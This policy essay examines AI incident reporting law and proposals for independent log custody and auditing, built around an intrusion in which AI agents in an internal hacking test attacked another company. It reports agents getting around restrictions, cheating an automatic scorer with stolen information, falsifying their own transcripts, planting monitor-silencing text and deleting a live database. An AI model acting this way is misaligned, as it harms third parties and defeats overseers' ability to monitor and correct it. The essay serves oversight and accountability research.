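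The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover what happened. Küsters, of the German think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, and that the reporting duty applies only to providers of models already on the market. The model that led the attack was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

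But OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol was a released product, available in Europe, whose provider had to secure it and report serious incidents. The exemption covers testing "prior to" release, so on its face it does not fit a test of Sol. OpenAI could reply that Sol accounted for only a small share of the agents in the attack, but this seems weak because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly.

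The Commission may also have authority over the unreleased model. Sources in Stanciuc's report said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. But the duty falls on providers of models with systemic risk, and it is unclear whether a company owes it for a model it has not yet put on the market.

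EU tech chief Virkkunen considers the existing legislation adequate, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That is plausible because if the research model had attacked without Sol, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the incident, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same harm.

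### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 start in January 2027, so only California's was in force during the intrusion. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that all three require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define it identically. It can be any of the following:

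- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, resulting in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

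California requires developers to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's deadline will be 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. California's maximum fine is also $1 million per violation, for developers above the same revenue threshold.

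The reports can be very short. A report in California must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the statement might read: "Between 11 and 13 July, models in an internal cybersecurity test gained access to another company's systems without permission." That would be accurate, but it would leave out the earlier warnings, which OpenAI later disclosed voluntarily.

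California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could face a penalty for making one in its report. But a report is easier to keep true and uninformative when the law requires little in it, and SB 53 does not require the developer to attach or keep a transcript. A developer that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the unredacted text for five years, but this mainly preserves safety policies and summaries of risk assessments. Alabama, relying on consumer law, has subpoenaed far more from OpenAI than it would have received under any of these reporting rules.

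### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the intrusion under definitions like California's. Three of the four categories require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse, and nobody was hurt. The fourth, deception, has several parts, and the incident must satisfy all of them.

Arnold and Llerena are unsure whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they may simply have used every means available. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before Wijk and colleagues found the falsified transcripts, which make deception easier to show. However, the law concerns deception that subverts a developer's "controls or monitoring", and OpenAI could argue that the automatic scorer, which the agents were apparently trying to deceive,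 is neither.

The exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour probably does not help OpenAI. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment, but Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had designed it to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest part to establish. The intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities could increase its potential for harm, so skill at hacking cannot be enough. The best argument for increased risk is that California's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes models carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evading their developer's control. The agents did both, though on a much smaller scale than the law describes.

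A reporting duty can be weak when it depends on several conditions that are each open to dispute. Suppose a lawyer estimates a 70% chance that a court would find deception, an 80% chance that the testing exception would not apply, and a 40% chance that the court would find increased catastrophic risk. If the three questions are independent, the chance that the incident was reportable is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 22%. A company that preferred not to report the incident could defend that choice in good faith.

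Arnold and Llerena's strongest objection is that the law requires answers too early. It often takes a thorough investigation to establish whether a model deceived its developer and how much danger this reveals. If OpenAI had discovered the incident on 20 July, California's deadline for reporting it would have been 4 August, but Wijk and colleagues learned about the falsified transcripts only in mid-August. An agent that falsifies its own transcript may also remove the evidence that would make the incident reportable.

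### The case for narrow triggers

A narrow definition still has advantages. Suppose a developer runs a million agents a day and one in 10,000 works around a restriction. If each case required a report, the state would get 100 a day, or 36,500 a year, and its staff could easily miss an important one. Companies that monitored their agents well would also report more incidents, which might make them look less safe, and some might respond by monitoring less. During a serious incident, the people who could write the report may be busy trying to stop the agents.

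Arnold and Llerena accept part of this argument. They would require more burdensome disclosures only for narrow categories of incidents, and use wider categories where a report takes little work. They also suggest that a developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller report after resolving the incident, and that laws could allow anonymous or combined reports. NHTSA already sets different deadlines for serious and minor crashes.

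The state laws require reports of only a narrow set of incidents, and a report may be only a few sentences long. The burden on developers is a weak justification for these limits, since OpenAI published far more than the minimum within days of identifying its role. A better reason for caution is that an early report may describe a security flaw nobody has fixed, but that risk justifies keeping the report confidential for a while, as California largely does, rather than leaving the incident unreported.

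Even a wide reporting trigger would not reveal an incomplete log, because a developer reports what it knows. If its records omit an agent's attempt to get past a block, the developer may sincerely believe there was none. Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to addressing this. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to the harness could run the same test for missing entries as the AI Office's experts. But if the audit takes place months after an incident, the developer may have deleted the transcripts.

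## Proposals for outside custody of logs and access for auditors

Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but what those audits can reveal will be limited by the access auditors get. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only prompt a model and read its replies will miss problems they could find with its weights, documentation and training data. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest is a time-limited audit of one system, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditor.

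Both papers are mainly about whether a company's systems and practices are safe. An auditor investigating an incident needs the records of a particular run and has to find out who has held them since.

### From a written summary to a live feed

Suppose the retailer hires an auditor to find out why the agent deleted the store's live database. Any of four faults could mislead the auditor. The developer's summary might leave out the words "old test copy". An engineer might edit the employee's instruction the next morning. The developer might erase the transcript after 30 days, or the harness might never have saved the reply in which the model asked for a backup.

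| Access | Misleading summary | Edited instruction | Erased transcript | Unsaved backup request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary | Missed | Missed | Contents lost | Missed |
| Selected extracts | Caught if they include the instruction | Missed | Contents lost, apart from the extracts | Missed |
| Complete logs on the developer's premises | Caught | Caught only with an earlier checkpoint | Contents lost unless the auditor arrives in time | Caught by comparison with the model-call log |
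| Copy held outside | Caught | Caught if the copy left before the edit | Contents survive | Caught if the copy includes the model-call log |
| Live feed | Caught | Caught | Contents survive | Caught if the feed includes the model-call log |

An auditor who has only a written account can still test the account's reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

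Auditors who can read the internal version of a report can also detect when the public version is slanted. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in its private report and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but it made the speed-up sound smaller. METR still had to rely on Anthropic for the underlying figures.

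A hash proof can show that each entry in an extract belongs to the original log, but not that the extract includes every relevant entry. The developer could give the retailer's auditor every entry from 10:03 onwards and leave out the instruction the employee gave at 10:02. Extracts are much better evidence if the auditor chooses them, for example by asking for a random sample or for everything the agent did that day.

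An auditor who can read complete logs on the developer's premises can follow a lead without asking permission at each step. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment, workspace and internal tools. METR had much less access at OpenAI, where investigators had to request each set of data. But the auditor still sees only what the developer's systems display, so an instruction edited before the visit would look the same as an unedited one. A second team also cannot easily repeat the work if the data never leave the building.

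The developer can't reach a copy held by an outside party, just as it couldn't reach the Key Largo car's computer while it was in police storage. But the copy only preserves what the record contained when the copy was made, so one made after the edit would contain the edited instruction.

A live feed leaves almost no time to edit the logs. It would also let an outsider react during an incident, for example by telling the developer to copy a disk before rebuilding the machine. It might not prevent much harm, because an agent can act faster than people respond. The retailer's agent deleted the database in two minutes. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that had reached an outside chatbot through the internet's address-lookup system. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes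 later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run.

No form of access reveals an action that nobody recorded. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A regulator relying on a feed from that system could have missed the same activity that the system missed.

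### Checkpoints lodged with a regulator

The cheapest technical proposal leaves the log with the developer and gives a regulator only checkpoints. Every hour, the developer would send a signed checkpoint containing a 32-byte hash of the log and the number of entries so far. A year of hourly hashes from one log takes up about 280 kilobytes, so the regulator could easily store them. The developer could still rewrite anything logged since the last checkpoint without detection.

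A checkpoint cannot restore a lost log. If the developer erased the transcript on schedule, the regulator could show how many entries had disappeared but not what they contained. The proposal therefore works only if the developer has a duty to keep the log and the regulator has a right to demand it. It also assumes that every run is logged and that someone compares the log with the checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with a blockchain in place of the regulator, but no frontier developer is publicly known to lodge checkpoints with a regulator.

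### Encrypted logs in escrow

Escrow would protect against deletion too. The developer would encrypt each transcript when the run ended and send it to a custodian, who could store the file but not read it. It is difficult to decide who should hold the decryption key, because a developer with the only copy could refuse to open the file, and a custodian with a copy could read everything.

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) offers a way to split the key. Take a key that is simply the number 7. The developer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and hands out three points on it:

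- the developer keeps (1, 10);
- the custodian gets (2, 13);
- the regulator gets (3, 16).

Any two points determine the line. From their two points, the custodian and the regulator can see that y rises by 3 at each step, follow the line back to x = 0 and recover the key, 7, without the developer's help. One point is not enough, because a line through it could cross the y-axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a prime, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

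A dishonest developer could deposit random data, which looks just like an encrypted transcript. The custodian and the regulator can discourage this by having a program open a random sample of files and check that each contains a proper transcript. If 1% of the files are junk, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling would almost certainly miss a single false file among a million. But the developer would have to know which run to hide before depositing the file, so a deposit deadline of minutes protects much better than one of weeks.

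Escrow works only if the custodian and the regulator don't combine their shares without good reason, and if the transcript was accurate when the developer encrypted it. Software companies have long put source code in escrow so that customers can maintain a product if its maker goes bankrupt. No frontier developer appears to have put its agents' transcripts in escrow.

### Logging by a cloud host

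A cloud host can keep records that the developer doesn't write, such as which machines started, which accounts used them and how much data went where. If the agent had sent a 2-gigabyte customer list to another company's server at 10:03, the host's network log could show about 2 gigabytes leaving, although encryption would normally hide the contents. The network log would not show the agent saving the list to another disk in the same machine.

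Cloud hosts already offer their customers much of this. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, records the commands a customer's accounts send to Amazon's cloud and can produce a signed file of hashes every hour. But the customer normally decides which detailed events to log and where to store the logs. A developer would have to give up some of that control for the records to count as independent.

The host also needs to be disinterested. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so some of the obvious record-keepers would lose money if an incident damaged the developer. Google runs its own models in its own data centres, so they have no outside host. Frontier developers rent computers from cloud companies, but none has announced an arrangement that sends the host's logs directly to an auditor.

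### Hardware that attests which software ran

An auditor who has reviewed the harness needs to know that the developer's servers were running the same version. Remote attestation can show this on processors that contain a secret key from the factory. When a program loads, the processor computes a hash that identifies it. The auditor then sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs the number together with the hash. Because the number is fresh, the auditor knows the answer is new. If the developer had changed one line of the harness to drop awkward tool calls from the logs, the hash would not match that of the version the auditor reviewed.

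Attestation identifies a program without showing that it works properly. The ordinary release of SWE-agent would pass every time and still drop the tool calls it rejected. Someone has to read the source code, then rebuild the program from it and confirm that the hash matches the attested one.

The method also assumes that nobody can extract the key, which is risky when the developer under investigation owns the machine. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer with its own data centre has.

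Apple has used attestation for AI since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes a log of the servers' software, and the phone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running a listed version. To protect privacy, Apple designed the servers to keep nothing from a request after answering it, whereas an investigator would want a record. No frontier developer is publicly known to attest the software that writes its agents' logs.

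### What METR wants investigators to be able to do

METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents on 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed the terms of its work at OpenAI. It wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least to review those investigations in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two sets of questions. The first covers what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived anyone, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. The second covers causes, such as whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

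To answer these questions, METR wants researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with AI classifiers. In the retailer's case, a classifier could go through the agent's training runs and count how often the agent deleted something without a backup and still got a good score. If such deletions usually scored well, the agent may have learned to skip the backup. For the most thorough inquiries, METR also suggests ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes.

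This is far more than logs can provide, because even a perfect transcript records only one run. It is also more than METR got at OpenAI, where the research model that led the attack was unavailable. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation.

In METR's second proposal, Rein argues that transcripts, reasoning and other outputs from AI systems should count as "untrusted input", and that the tools which record and display them are security-critical. Software engineers use "untrusted input" for anything a stranger might have written to make a program misbehave. An agent could add a line to its transcript that tells an AI monitor to report nothing unusual. Wijk and colleagues found that during the Hugging Face intrusion, agents learned to make a transcript display one command when they had run another.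 Following Rein's advice would mean keeping the recorder on a machine that the agent cannot reach and testing it as carefully as a payment system.

Rein finds some comfort in how much evidence recent misbehaving agents left behind, but this comfort is limited because people mostly learn about the incidents that leave evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, including some in which the agents tried to cover their tracks.

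### A federal investigator and other institutions

METR's proposals depend on companies agreeing to them. Arnold and Llerena called on Congress in the *Guardian* in September 2026 to create a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. After a serious AI incident, the body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. They point out that no existing agency has both the legal mandate and the technical expertise. Alabama's attorney general, for instance, can subpoena OpenAI's records but may not have staff who can interpret a million-token transcript.

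The proposal would let the new body open an investigation only after a clear trigger, and would confine the investigation to that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face several parallel inquiries. The choice of trigger would determine which incidents the body could investigate. A trigger that required deaths or heavy losses would have excluded the Hugging Face intrusion. A single retailer's deleted database would probably never qualify, just as the NTSB leaves most road crashes to others, so the retailer would still depend on a lawsuit.

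The body would also need other agencies to share information with it. Arnold and Llerena had complained in July that some state laws restrict the sharing of what developers report about their internal use of models. They noted that the EU AI Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under an agreement, so an American investigator might learn of an incident at an American company from the Commission.

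METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI agent incidents on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reported progress on SB 813, a California bill about independent verification organisations, which would assess AI developers.

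Experts have agreed on auditability in principle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its companion report on AI agents makes auditability one of ten principles for managing their risks. The report spreads responsibility across developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. It concludes that no single actor can make agents trustworthy, which fits the case for records from several parties. However, the consensus has no legal force. Bengio and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

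### Users' privacy and companies' secrets

A transcript from the retailer's agent might contain the names and addresses of shoppers who never agreed to let a regulator read them. This privacy objection is strongest against a live feed of everyone's conversations, weaker against escrow because most files would stay unread, and barely applies to checkpoints. Even if the retailer agreed to disclose the records of its own run, the shoppers' details would still need protection.

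Internal safety tests raise fewer privacy problems because agents, not customers, generate most of the text. Outsiders are also least likely to have their own records of these tests. A developer that cites users' privacy to justify keeping such a test secret should have to show whose privacy is at stake.

Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for keeping those transcripts confidential, since the transcripts may reveal what an unreleased model can do and how the company trained it. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It instead shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions, which means the public has to trust the evaluators rather than the company.

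A British House of Commons committee tested this arrangement in November, when it asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a METR report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, refused on 4 December because the redacted details could help other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for keeping the material from the public but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

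Byrne's argument is stronger than White's. The risk White described comes from competitors reading the report, and they would not see a confidential copy unless it leaked. American road regulators already receive unredacted crash reports from Tesla on similar terms. The committee might need technical advisers to make much use of the details, but it could choose ones who had no part in METR's work.

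### Leaks from the auditor

Every extra copy of a log is another target for thieves. METR holds confidential material, including unreleased models' outputs, and in August it published an account of two security incidents of its own (METR, 2026).

In March, a METR researcher ran agents on a personal cloud server, using an app with a flaw that silently switched off its login page. Attackers found the server, asked an agent for its access key and got it. In the three weeks before METR noticed, they used about $600,000 worth of free model credits. The key worked only for public models. METR suspects that the attackers found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites, possibly the Certificate Transparency logs. Those logs are public so that false certificates can be detected, but they may also have helped the attackers find the server.

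The second incident is closer to what developers fear. In early May, while attackers were probing METR's systems, a bug in its public transcript viewer could have let someone read unpublished evaluation data. The viewer's database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had accidentally included outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. In February, METR (2026) had described controls that let its researchers see transcripts only from models they were authorised to use, but those controls did not protect the data once they were in the wrong database.

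METR believes that nobody took the sensitive data, because an attacker would have had to discover the bug, find the right transcripts and download them without causing a single error message. METR considers that highly unlikely and is probably right, but outsiders are again relying on an organisation's reading of its own logs. METR has since expanded its logging of database queries, which suggests that the earlier records were less complete.

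The incidents are a good argument against giving auditors readable copies of everything, but a weaker one against escrow, because a thief who broke into the custodian's systems would get encrypted files and one share of each key. Leaving the only copy with the developer isn't a safe alternative either, since OpenAI's agents gained control of some of the company's own systems in July.

### Candour, cost and goodwill

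Companies may volunteer less information if doing so leads to an investigation. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. Requiring every developer to report would remove much of that disadvantage. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company gains by assessing less. Similarly, a developer that must show auditors all its existing logs could gain by keeping fewer, so the auditors' right of access should come with a rule about which logs developers must keep.

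Storing the logs is inexpensive. If a developer's agents complete a million runs a day and each run adds 100,000 tokens of new text, at roughly four bytes per token, the logs grow by 400 gigabytes a day, or 72 terabytes over six months. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing those six months of logs would cost $1,440 a month. A developer a hundred times larger would pay $144,000 a month, which is still a small sum for a company of that size.

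People and computing for the analysis cost much more. METR's team used about $400,000 in model credits during its six days at OpenAI, so twenty similar inquiries a year would use about $8 million. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but that money also has to fund its other research. A small company that rents someone else's model could not afford inquiries on this scale, which is a good reason to limit the heaviest duties to the largest developers.

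The most serious objection is that the auditor needs the developer's permission to be there. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

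The terms Anthropic announced a month later address part of this criticism. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are clearly better than those Jurkovic and colleagues worked under, which would have allowed Anthropic to block the whole review.

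Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but those examiners are more independent. Their powers come from the law, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Several evaluators would be harder to pressure than one, especially if they could check each other's results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

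### How AI incidents differ from crashes

Most of these institutional proposals draw on transport investigations, where investigators usually have a wreck to examine and police can keep its computer in storage for five years. The physical evidence of an agent's incident may be on servers that thousands of other customers are still using. NHTSA can impound a car for 72 hours, but officials could not do the same with a data centre without cutting off all of those customers.

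Investigators could demand copies of the evidence. Digital evidence is easier to handle than a wreck because several laboratories can examine identical copies at once. After its March incident, METR stopped the compromised server, copied its contents, and made a copy of the researcher's laptop before wiping it. Investigators who have the model and the saved inputs can also replay the minutes before a deletion many times, which they cannot do with a car crash.

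Cars of the same model are also very similar, so a finding about one usually applies to the rest. If a developer updates its harness every day, an auditor who arrives six weeks after the retailer's loss will find that it has changed about 42 times. Cars now receive software updates too, but less often. A rule could require developers to keep a working copy of every version involved in a reported incident, including the model's weights, its standing instructions and the harness.

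An EDR's 200 speed readings fit on one page, but an AI incident record can be too long for a person to read, even if it is easy to store. If the 1,300 or so transcripts from the Hugging Face inquiry averaged three million tokens each, they would fit on a 16-gigabyte memory stick, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need almost a century of full-time work to read them. Investigators of AI incidents therefore have to rely on AI readers, and they need a way to check what those readers miss.

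The comparison with cars is weakest when the developer owns every machine involved. A car crashes on a public road in front of witnesses, and someone other than its maker usually has it afterward, but an agent that misbehaves in an internal test may leave no record outside the developer's systems. A custodian would need to receive transcripts of these internal tests routinely, because no outsider would know there was anything to ask for.
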